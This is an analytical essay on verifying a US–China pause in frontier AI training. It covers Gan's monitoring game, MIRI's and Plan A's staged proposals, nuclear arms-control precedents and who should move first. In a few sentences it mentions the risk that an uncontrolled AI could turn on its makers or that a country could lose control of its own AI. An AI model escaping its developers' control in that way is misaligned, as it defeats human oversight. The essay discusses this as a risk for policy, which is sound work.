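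The leader could also try to slow the follower. Halving diffusion, which Gan uses as a stand-in for better security around algorithms, lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, his stand-in for hardware restrictions, lengthens it to 13.3. Security has the larger effect partly because he fitted the model so that diffusion supplies most of the follower's early progress.

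### When both countries would rather comply

Gan adds a game, played at a single review date, to find out whether two governments would accept a pause and keep to it. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or secretly advance. When only one side cheats and the monitors find out in time, the other side restarts and both race. If they don't find out in time, the cheater gets its breakout.

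Each outcome has a value for each country, which Gan calculates as the value of what survives minus the costs:

- C, both pause: (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − k
- T, a country breaks out and the other doesn't respond: (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
- R, both race: (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- S, a country waits while the other advances: (1 − p₁)Y − k

Y is the value of surviving and Z is the extra value of strategic control over the other country. χ is the share of that control a country would have in an even contest. The catastrophe risks p₀, p₁ and p₂ apply when neither, one or both countries advance. Developing AI costs c and pausing costs k. Gan sets Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = ½, the three risks at 10%, 20% and 40%, c = 0.8 and k = 0.2, which gives these payoffs:

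| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings a month while someone is cheating, and let w be the response window in months. Gan subtracts the time needed to restart from the catch-up time before calling the rest the window. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country complies if C is worth at least as much as the gamble between T and R, which requires

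m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

The symbol ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and here it equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more intense monitoring. But a country will join only if the monitoring costs no more than it gains from cooperating. If each unit of m costs η, this means

η × m ≤ C − R

Cooperation is possible when some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions for both countries. Gan sets η at 27, and the gain C − R is 1.5, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The window must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

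Even when the conditions hold, racing remains an equilibrium. If each government expects the other to advance, each does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6). Good monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government must also expect the other to cooperate.

The threat to restart also has to be believable, so a government that discovers cheating must prefer a dangerous race to waiting. With these payoffs it does, because R is larger than S.

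### Deterring a cheat without catching it

Monitoring that meets Gan's condition would usually fail the test at the start of this section. With a 12-month window, deterrence needs only 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the chance of catching a breakout in time is 32%, and the average wait for a finding is about 31 months. The follower still complies because being caught would cut its payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

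A government might reasonably refuse to rely on those odds for its security. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% probability of detection for the most sensitive nuclear material at declared sites. To catch 90% of breakouts within 12 months, the parties would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as deterrence requires. At Gan's price this would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from cooperating. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70% before both countries would pay for it.

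The monitors would also have to be good at finding every kind of violation, because a state that cheats can choose the kind they are worst at finding. Baker found no case of a state diverting enough material for a weapon from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which those safeguards failed to detect. Gan's single number m doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of violation. For an AI agreement, m should be the rate for the violation that inspectors are least likely to find, which is probably a hidden site run by a small, loyal team.

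### When the agreement runs out of time

As the window shrinks, deterring a violation takes more monitoring, and eventually the cost exceeds the gain of 1.5. In the main example, the pause is due to last 36 months and restarting takes no time.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Cost to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
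| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that date inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would think it worth the cost. This matters for long pauses such as the five-year one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the inputs one at a time:

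| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, under verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
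| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower's own research is 42% as fast as the leader's, up from 13% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never possible |

Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous. Gan's simulation suggests it would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third, so he lowers p₀ from 10% to 6.8%. Complying then has a slightly higher payoff, which makes cheating less tempting, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. This looks like an easy addition if the inspectors who check the pause can also check the safety work.

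If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8, because the rest of the 36-month pause is by then shorter than the catch-up time, and the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day.

Slow restarts do more damage than the table shows. The fastest data-centre build that Finke cites took four months. If a leader needed that long to restart, interpolating between Gan's figures suggests that it would lose the basis for cooperation at about month 4.

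An agreement is hardest to reach between rivals with similar amounts of compute. From the first day, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible again, at least at the start, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, below the 4.4-month catch-up time.

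If the two countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats moves ahead immediately, and the window depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement is possible at Gan's price. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan describes the calibration behind month 18.9 as illustrative and says no evidence guides his values for survival and control, so the date is not a forecast. The cost of monitoring is also a chosen number, in the same abstract units as the payoffs, so no one can say whether a particular inspection system would cost 13.5, 27 or 54. The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and he says he checked all the output himself. The game's arithmetic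 is easy to redo by hand, so the assumptions are a bigger worry than the algebra.

One of those assumptions concerns the leader's own window, the time the follower needs to respond if the leader cheats, which Gan sets at 12 months throughout the pause. When he lets it shrink as compute grows, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4, provided that 12 months of full-speed progress would make an American-style breakaway decisive.

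The result also assumes that catching up with the frozen frontier is decisive in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. If only reaching the top counts, the follower's breakout achieves nothing and this clock doesn't apply to it. The result therefore holds only if a temporary lead is useful, for example because the follower could exploit it before the leader recovers.

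The assumed risks also differ from those in Gan's own simulation, where the chance of catastrophe is 2.3% with a 36-month mutual pause and 80% with a race. With those figures, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. Its threat to do so becomes believable only after safety research has made racing less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable at once, but cooperation brings so little benefit that it ends at month 0.1.

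The temptation to cheat may be smaller than Gan assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country that wins the race might not be able to dominate the loser, which could steal the winning model or sabotage the winner's data centres. The winner might also lose control of its own AI. In their revised payoffs, racing against a restrained rival is worth no more than mutual restraint. In Gan's formula, T would then equal C, ξ would be zero, and neither side would need monitoring to deter it. Each side would still do best to race if its rival raced, so monitoring would still help by reassuring each that the other was not racing. Baker similarly argues that weak verification can tempt a state to cheat first because it fears that the other side will.

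Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real sensors raise false alarms, and if a government restarted after each one, the agreement would soon collapse. He counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the risk of exposing military secrets. These omissions make cooperation look easier than it would be. He also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier because each side would have more future benefits to lose.

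The general result is more reliable than the specific dates. More compute means a faster breakout in every variant with a follower behind the leader. Doubling the assumed 18 months of full-speed development moves the last date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

### What changes if the agreement also caps chips

The window shrinks because chips accumulate while training is paused. Gan treats that growth as given and doesn't model a cap on installed chips, so the effect of a cap is an inference from his equations. His proof that the window shrinks requires the follower's research capacity to grow. If it doesn't, the catch-up time stays the same throughout the pause. Setting growth to zero in the main example gives a catch-up time of about 15 months at any date, more than twice the critical window.

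For secret breakouts, the parties might get much of this benefit without capping total chips. If inspectors watch the declared chips properly, a government can train secretly only on hidden ones. Gan's follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. If the leader had the whole American stock of about 14 million H100-equivalents, that would be about 240,000 chips, a large number to hide. Tracking every new chip would stop a hidden stock from growing even while the declared stock expanded.

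In an open breakout, by contrast, the follower could use all its chips. China has about a seventh as many as the United States, which on Gan's square-root rule would make its own research about 38% as fast. His results for similar ratios put the last date for cooperation between months 2.5 and 8. Detection would take little time, so most of the window would go to deciding how to respond and restarting. A limit on total chips helps because it stops the declared stock from becoming a larger threat each year.

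Neither a chip cap nor better tracking would stop algorithms from improving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the same limit in deterrence by sabotage, in which states threaten to disable each other's most advanced AI projects. They expect such threats to slow AI for a while without halting it, because better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. Under an agreement, if published methods kept cutting the compute needed threefold a year, and each saving worked like extra chips, a violator would advance almost as fast as before. A rough calculation from Gan's equations moves the last date for detection from month 18.9 to about month 25. The parties would have to keep shortening the time allowed for detection, much as Baker suggested updating compute thresholds.

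A chip ceiling that moved the parties towards parity could even shorten the window, because the follower would be closer to the case in which it catches up in 4.4 months. The parties would need cheaper monitoring or faster responses before they evened out their chip holdings.

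## Ordering the stages and setting conditions between them

A pause becomes harder to protect as it goes on, because growing chip stocks shorten the time a secret breakout needs. That is a reason to impose strict limits early, but much of the monitoring they require is still at the laboratory stage. Staging is a compromise in which the parties begin with limits they can already check and tighten them as the checks improve.

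### Reasons to start small, and what it costs

Nobody knows how often power sensors would raise false alarms across a working data centre. If a strict cap depended on them from the first day, a week of false alarms could end the agreement. Starting with a loose cap would let inspectors learn the error rate while mistakes mattered less. The early stages would also provide other missing information, such as how much compute today's frontier models take to train.

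A government that had already registered its data centres and trained inspectors could also impose a cap much faster once one became politically acceptable. In the *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement, MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the full text at once, but it thinks a crisis or near miss could quickly change what they will accept.

Delay carries its own risks. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson uses "dry tinder" to mean the stock of chips and unused algorithms that builds up during a slowdown and would speed up any later race. Davidson adds that more companies and countries become able to join such a race. If the timetable is announced, a government that expects inspectors to start counting chips in a year can hide some before they arrive, and companies that expect a freeze will hurry to start large training runs.

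The first stage may also be the last. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

A slowdown that comes too early can do harm, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), a forum post by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan. It can use up political support and the leader's advantage while chips accumulate, and safety research on weak models may not carry over to stronger ones. The co-author still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none.

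Most of these objections apply more to slow staging than to staging itself. Chip tracking should start at once in any version, because a chip that leaves the factory unrecorded may be very hard to find later. The test-ban problem is harder to solve, and the parties can probably best protect themselves by writing the later stages into the initial agreement.

### MIRI's path from a declaration to a treaty

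Scher and colleagues set out six stages in an appendix, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Both governments start tracking chips and funding research on verification.

In the second stage, the governments set up secure channels between their senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Once a year each government confidentially describes its most consequential AI systems, the hardware they run on, and the location and capacity of its data centres. It does not share the models' parameters or algorithms. Each side also warns the other before training or deploying a model above an agreed size.

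The two governments then negotiate the caps and test ways of checking chip use. The whole agreement takes effect in stage four. In stage five the world works on making superintelligence safe, and on the unemployment, misuse and concentration of power it could bring, before building it in stage six.

The United States and China have taken some of these steps out of order. Their dialogue and planned incident channel resemble parts of stage two, but the September texts don't include the stage-one promise about cyberattacks.

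The diplomatic steps are gradual, but nothing caps training until stage four, when the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect all at once. That threshold is about a thousand times below Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Only the registration of chip clusters is phased in. Scher and colleagues give no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next, so a government could stay at stage two without breaking any promise.

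### Plan A begins with the strictest limit

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its AI 2027 scenario, released Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a call to slow everything down. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends the plan rather than forecasting it. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan's main dates are an agreement in 2029, a pause in 2035 and a restart in 2040.

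In the first step, each country publicly declares its compute and all new training stops, according to an unofficial *Executive summary* (2026) of the plan. The halt would probably be enforced by checking that chips are running only inference. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two governments would take control of the hardware. They would direct new chips to licensed customers, trace old ones through sales records, and move nearly all of the old ones to data centres that the other side could audit. The plan's estimate is that 98.5% of existing chips would be found.

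Training resumes after long negotiations, under a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate. Companies publish their training methods but keep their models' parameters secret. In 2035, when AI systems match the best human experts, the parties pause again and use those systems to work on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

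Plan A therefore loosens its limits over time, while the MIRI path tightens them. The difference comes partly from how long each group expects to need. Plan A assumes that capable AI could do much of the safety research and that a deal is unlikely to last. In a post, one co-author puts the chance that a deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. At a constant annual risk, that is nearly 7% a year, or 29% over a five-year pause.

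The authors also describe an alternative, Plan S. In its best versions, the world stops making frontier AI more capable, then resumes after several years of planning. They would prefer Plan S if they expected the deal to be stable and saw little safety benefit in building stronger models early.

| Stage | What it limits | What the parties verify | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI 1: declaration | Some uses of AI, including first cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Nothing jointly; each state tracks chips and research | Not specified |
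| MIRI 2: disclosure | Nothing; notice of large runs | Little; yearly confidential reports | Not specified |
| MIRI 3: negotiation | Nothing binding on training | Trials of chip-use checks | An agreed treaty |
| MIRI 4: full agreement | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored clusters, some research | Chips, their use, factories and research | Not specified |
| MIRI 5: preparation | The same, with changes as needed | The same | Solutions to alignment and related problems |
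| MIRI 6: superintelligence | Not specified | Continued safety coordination | Final stage |
| Plan A, 2029: halt | All new training | Declared compute; inference-only use | Agreement on rules for resuming |
| Plan A, early 2030s: growth | Capability, under a rising ceiling | Audited sites and published methods | AI at the level of top experts |
| Plan A, 2035: pause | Any further rise in capability | The same | Confidence that AI is aligned |
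| Plan A, 2040: restart | Speed, as far as safety requires | Not specified | Final stage |

The 2040 date is less firm than it looks. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that in a July interview Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, treated the pause as open-ended if alignment remains unsolved. But inspectors can't verify alignment by counting, as they can with chips, so the decision to restart would rest on expert judgement, and each government would have an interest in what the experts conclude.

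*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a forum critique, objects that the plan has no procedure for such decisions. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they settle it. The critic argues that governments would hesitate to give each other so much power over their economies without better rules for disagreements. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the status quo, and invited proposals for a better one. The arrangement may be an improvement, but the reply doesn't resolve the critic's doubt about whether governments would sign it.

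### The data centres in Mongolia

Plan A lets the total number of chips grow throughout. It favors improving models through more compute rather than better algorithms, because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. But Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before.

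The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each would be exposed to the rival's forces. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own machines rather than let the other seize them. Davidson says American chips would also need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. Both countries would keep an agreed reserve of older hardware elsewhere, so that after a breakdown they would return to roughly the balance they started with.

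That is a lot to expect from one mechanism. Davidson thinks accumulated compute matters little to someone who already expects a race to end in disaster, but much more if the original risk was about 10% and a shortage of compute would have kept AI progress slow. To a reader who holds the second view, capping installed chips early looks safer than planning to destroy them later.

In his forum post, however, the co-author estimates a 95% chance of a very good future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% with ten years of crude compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses about his own plan, but they point to a weakness in caps that treat all training alike. The parties could reduce that weakness by reserving some monitored compute for safety work.

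Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

### From SALT I to START I

The American and Soviet nuclear agreements are the best-known case of rivals moving from a freeze to inspections and then to large reductions.

| Agreement | Timing | Limit | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
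| SALT I | Talks from November 1969; signed May 1972 | Five-year freeze on missile launchers | Satellites and other national technical means |
| INF Treaty | Signed December 1987; in force June 1988 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | On-site inspections, with monitors at a missile plant in each country |
| START I | Talks from 1982; signed July 1991; in force December 1994 | 6,000 counted warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each, within seven years | Data exchanges, on-site inspections and missile-test data |

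SALT I needed no inspectors because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and Scher and colleagues borrow that wording from the companion treaty on missile defence. SALT I froze the number of launchers but did not limit the warheads on each missile. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads, and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on chips could fail in the same way if it did not account for improvements in algorithms.

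The next step took much longer. SALT II was signed in 1979 but never entered into force, because President Carter shelved ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Moscow had long resisted inspections on its territory, which it regarded as a cover for spying. Verification had improved since 1972, but the decisive change was political, when Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to accept inspections. Within three years of the INF Treaty's entry into force, the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

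START I built on the INF inspections, and the two governments also tested some of its procedures in trial inspections before signing it. The treaty lowered the warhead limit in fixed steps, to 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. Both sides met the last limit in December 2001, even though the Soviet Union collapsed between the treaty's signature and its entry into force.

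The arms control record supports putting stages within one treaty more than it supports negotiating a series of treaties. Under START I, the parties made reductions by dates they had already accepted. SALT I did not oblige the parties to negotiate the INF Treaty, which came 15 years later.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a closer model for stage conditions. Before the main nuclear sanctions ended, Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, ship out most of its enriched uranium and disable a reactor core. The IAEA certified in January 2016 that Iran had done so, and the sanctions ended the same day. The condition worked as designed, but the United States still left the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. Alexander cites this deal, and the expiry of the last START treaty in 2026, as reasons not to plan on decades of cooperation.

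AI also advances far too quickly for the Cold War schedule. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about sixteenfold in the 30 months that SALT I took to negotiate, and more than 2,000-fold over START I's seven years of reductions. Companies also have more to lose from a freeze than missile builders did, because data centres earn money every day, unlike missiles in silos.

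Nuclear weapons pose little danger to the country that owns them, whereas an uncontrolled AI could turn on its makers, a difference that Kokotajlo says favours restraint. He thinks a better comparison is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs worked together continuously while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. Such constant contact might shorten the gaps between stages, but in the 1940s the two governments had a common enemy.

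### An illustrative timetable

The timetable below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Month 0 is the day the agreement takes effect.

| Stage | Limit | Verification | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Months 0–6 | 30 days' notice of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP; no cap | Register of sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, factory records, satellites, site visits | Counts match at 60 randomly chosen sites; no large undeclared site remains unexplained |
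| 2. Months 6–18 | No run above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Resident inspectors, billing records, site power use, interviews | Fewer than 60,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for on each side |
| 3. Months 18–30 | The same, plus a cap on installed chips at the audited totals | Serial numbers, chip and memory output, certified destruction | Monitors find 29 out of 29 hidden test runs on real clusters |
| 4. From month 30 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then 5 × 10²⁵ from month 42 | Chip sensors, slow links, re-running of samples, challenge inspections | Yearly review of search results and the abilities of permitted models |

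Stage 1 relies on methods that exist now. Sixty site visits are enough for a useful check, because if one site in twenty had a false count, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such site. Factories would report their output from the first day, even though the chip cap comes later.

The stage 2 freeze is slightly above the estimate for Astra. Breaking it within a year would take about 63,000 hidden chips, and satellites and staff have a fair chance of revealing that many. The accounting condition is hard to satisfy, especially for the United States, because 60,000 chips is about 3% of China's total but only 0.4% of America's. Using the same percentage for both countries would let the United States leave seven times as many chips unexplained as China, though it would seem fairer. Even if Plan A's target of finding 98.5% of chips were met, 210,000 American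 chips would still be missing.

Stage 3 could come too late, because at the recent rate of growth the computing power sold each quarter would quadruple by month 18. One remedy is a temporary limit on factory output during stage 2. Inspectors could check that limit without having found every old chip.

The test before stage 4 would check the unproven sensors. An independent team would secretly start training runs on monitored clusters of at least 1,000 chips and try to disguise them. Detecting nine runs out of ten would prove very little, so the test would need more trials. Monitors that miss one run in ten would have less than a 5% chance of finding 29 in a row. The parties could allow one miss if they ran 46 trials.

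The lower caps are less severe than they look. By month 30 the freeze would be two years old, and a developer could do with 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP what took 2 × 10²⁷ at the start. The first tenfold cut would therefore only return abilities to about their level when the freeze began. Cutting the cap to 5 × 10²⁵ at month 42 would leave it 40 times lower than at the start, but the effective limit would be only about a third lower. If progress were slower, at 1.8-fold a year, the first cut would reduce the effective limit by two-thirds. If it were faster, at sixfold a year, the permitted models would still be getting stronger.

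Meanwhile, hidden clusters get harder to find. About 1,600 chips could exceed the last cap within a year, and no national chip count is accurate enough to rule out a hidden cluster of that size. Scher and Thiergart also warn that better methods for training across scattered sites weaken the case for exempting small clusters. The parties would have to rely on information from people and on challenge inspections, and accept that small breaches might go unnoticed.

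If the Plan A co-author's estimate of the risk is spread evenly over ten years, the deal has a 16% chance of breaking down or degrading before the first lower cap takes effect. Shorter stages would reduce that risk but leave less time to test the monitors.

### Signs that a stage is failing

Notification has failed if a company releases a model that outside experts estimate used well over 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and no notice was given. Earlier warning signs are several notices arriving after training has begun, or many projects being reported at just under the threshold.

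During the freeze, inspectors should compare each site's power use with its billing records and seek an explanation from any site that draws more power without serving more customers. Inspectors should also test models trained within the limits. Scher and colleagues would have the agreement's technical body do this to see whether the thresholds need to change. If permitted models keep improving as fast as before, the freeze isn't slowing AI progress, even if everyone is obeying it.

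Under the chip cap, a party looks suspicious if its chips seem to break far more often than its rival's, or if memory deliveries exceed the reported output of finished chips. In the last stage, the evidence may come from what researchers stop doing, such as publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

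A stage can also stall without anyone cheating. If missing a condition only extends the current stage, a government that prefers the looser limit can delay installing sensors and keep failing the test. Fixed dates would prevent this, as they did under START I, but they could bring in a strict cap before anyone could verify it. The parties could use dates for the freeze and the chip cap, which depend mostly on existing methods, and require the hidden-run test before each lower cap. If a party blocked that test, the chip cap would stay in force and its allowance of new chips would fall every six months until the test went ahead.

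## Deciding who moves first and how each step is matched

Even with an agreed timetable, one government may have to open a data centre to inspectors or stop a training run before it knows whether the other will do the same. If the other doesn't follow, the first has given up time or secrets for nothing, but if both wait, the agreement never starts.

### Two versions of the same choice

The table ranks four outcomes from one government's point of view, where 4 is the best and 1 the worst. To restrain means to keep within a limit on training, and to race means to train without one.

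| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It races while the other restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains while the other races | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the top two rows. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government most prefers to race alone, while in a stag hunt it most prefers that both show restraint and races only because it fears the other will. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to chase a hare.

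Suppose the United States visibly restrains first and China then chooses. If China prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, as in a stag hunt, it restrains too. If China prefers racing alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma, it races, and an American government that foresees this won't go first.

The two governments may also rank the outcomes differently. Suppose the United States most prefers to race alone, while China most prefers mutual restraint. If China restrains itself first, the United States takes advantage of it. If the United States goes first, China matches it, and the United States gets mutual restraint, its second-best outcome, instead of its third. So the government more tempted to race should go first, though its own officials are likely to argue the opposite.

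When neither side can see the other's choice, even a stag hunt takes some trust. In Gan's notation (T for racing alone, C for mutual restraint, R for a race, S for being left behind), restraint is the better choice if the chance *p* that the other side restrains satisfies

p > (R − S) / (R − S + C − T)

If the ranks are treated as amounts, *p* must exceed 50%. If being left behind is worth −5 instead of 1, *p* must exceed 87.5%. An essay in Lawfare argues that second place could mean annihilation if war broke out with a rival whose AI had given it unassailable military dominance. A government that believes this will want near certainty before it limits its own training. Inspections can provide some of that certainty, and early warning also makes being left behind less harmful because the government can restart in time.

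Cooperation is possible in a prisoner's dilemma too, if the parties divide the agreement into many steps. If each side stops cooperating for good once the other cheats, cheating gains T − C once and loses C − R in every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if the chance of a further round is at least (T − C)/(T − R), which is 50% with the ranks above and 32% with Gan's payoffs. This assumes that each side notices cheating before the next step and no single step gives the cheat a decisive lead. Small, visible steps therefore make sense even between governments that would each rather race alone.

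### Which game Washington and Beijing are in

Public statements are poor evidence, because a government that wants to race while its rival pauses has every reason to say that it is only afraid of the other side. A government's response to an offer of a pause it could check would be better evidence, because such an offer would remove the reason for its fear. The prisoner's dilemma would fit if the government still found reasons to continue, and the stag hunt would fit if it mostly haggled over inspections and early warning. Intelligence about how it plans to use a rival's pause would also help, as would its spending on verification, which is of little use to a government that means to race regardless.

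The evidence suggests that Washington's preferences are closer to those in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump said in September that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes many American policymakers as seeing the competition as zero-sum, because they expect the first country to reach human-level AI to use it for strategic gain.

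Some of the American reluctance to slow down may be fear. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, though American policy seemed to imply "the larger, the better". Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into useful computing without the chips. If Qian is right, better information about China could change American minds, unless Americans value the lead for its own sake.

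China's intentions are harder to judge. On 14 September a Chinese standards body warned that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. The same day, the state-owned China Daily dismissed American executives' calls to slow down as self-serving, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. These statements could come from a government that wants mutual restraint but distrusts the offer, or from one that is behind and wants time to catch up.

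### Four ways to open

| Opening | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The leader moves first | Its lead would survive if no reply came | The follower uses the time to catch up |
| The follower moves first | The leader races mainly out of fear of the follower | The leader accepts the concession and carries on |
| Both act on the same day | The steps are equal and easy to see | Either side can stall the talks that fix the date |
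| One side offers a reversible step and waits | Neither knows what the other wants | The step is too small to get an answer |

Acting on the same day does not protect either side afterwards. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear tests in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty and no inspections, and at the end of 1959 the United States said it no longer considered itself bound. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with almost no notice, starting a long series of tests that it had evidently prepared during the pause. A developer could prepare for the end of a training pause in much the same way, by saving up chips and untested algorithms.

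**The United States first.** The United States leads in AI and has about seven times as many chips as China. Chinese developers also learn a great deal from American models, so slowing the United States would slow China to some extent. *America First*, by mtslive, asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI on its own, since no other country can produce a frontier model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI comparison that put one leading Chinese model six to seven months behind an American one. The article suggests that new restrictions could widen the gap to nine months.

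The size of the lead is also the best argument against going first. A nine-month lead is short compared with the 30 months it took to negotiate SALT I, and the United States needs that same lead as time to respond if China cheats. It could pause alone for about a year, on Gan's figures. An American president who moved first could lose the lead before the talks produced anything.

One option is for China to pause first. This would remove the most common American argument against slowing down, and China would give up less than the United States because it isn't ahead. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describe China's existing, flexible system of mandatory model registration and testing, which could be a starting point for giving notice of large training runs.

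But if China paused first, it would be stopping in second place while the United States remained free to move further ahead. This is the wrong order if Washington is the more tempted of the two to keep advancing. American officials might also not recognise a Chinese pause as a concession, because a deliberate delay would look much like one caused by a chip shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it lacks chips.

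The United States is better placed to make the first significant concession, but neither country needs to begin by halting training, because each can offer smaller concessions first.

### What each side could offer

| Step | Who could offer it | Can the giver undo it? | Can the other side see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to buy chips | United States | Not after delivery | Yes |
| Licences to rent chips abroad | United States | Yes, by cutting off access | Yes |
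| A visit to one large data centre | Either | It can refuse further visits, but not take back what visitors learned | Yes |
| Notice of large training runs | Either | It can stop giving notice | Only in part |
| A halt to new large data centres | Either | Yes, after a construction delay | Yes, by satellite |

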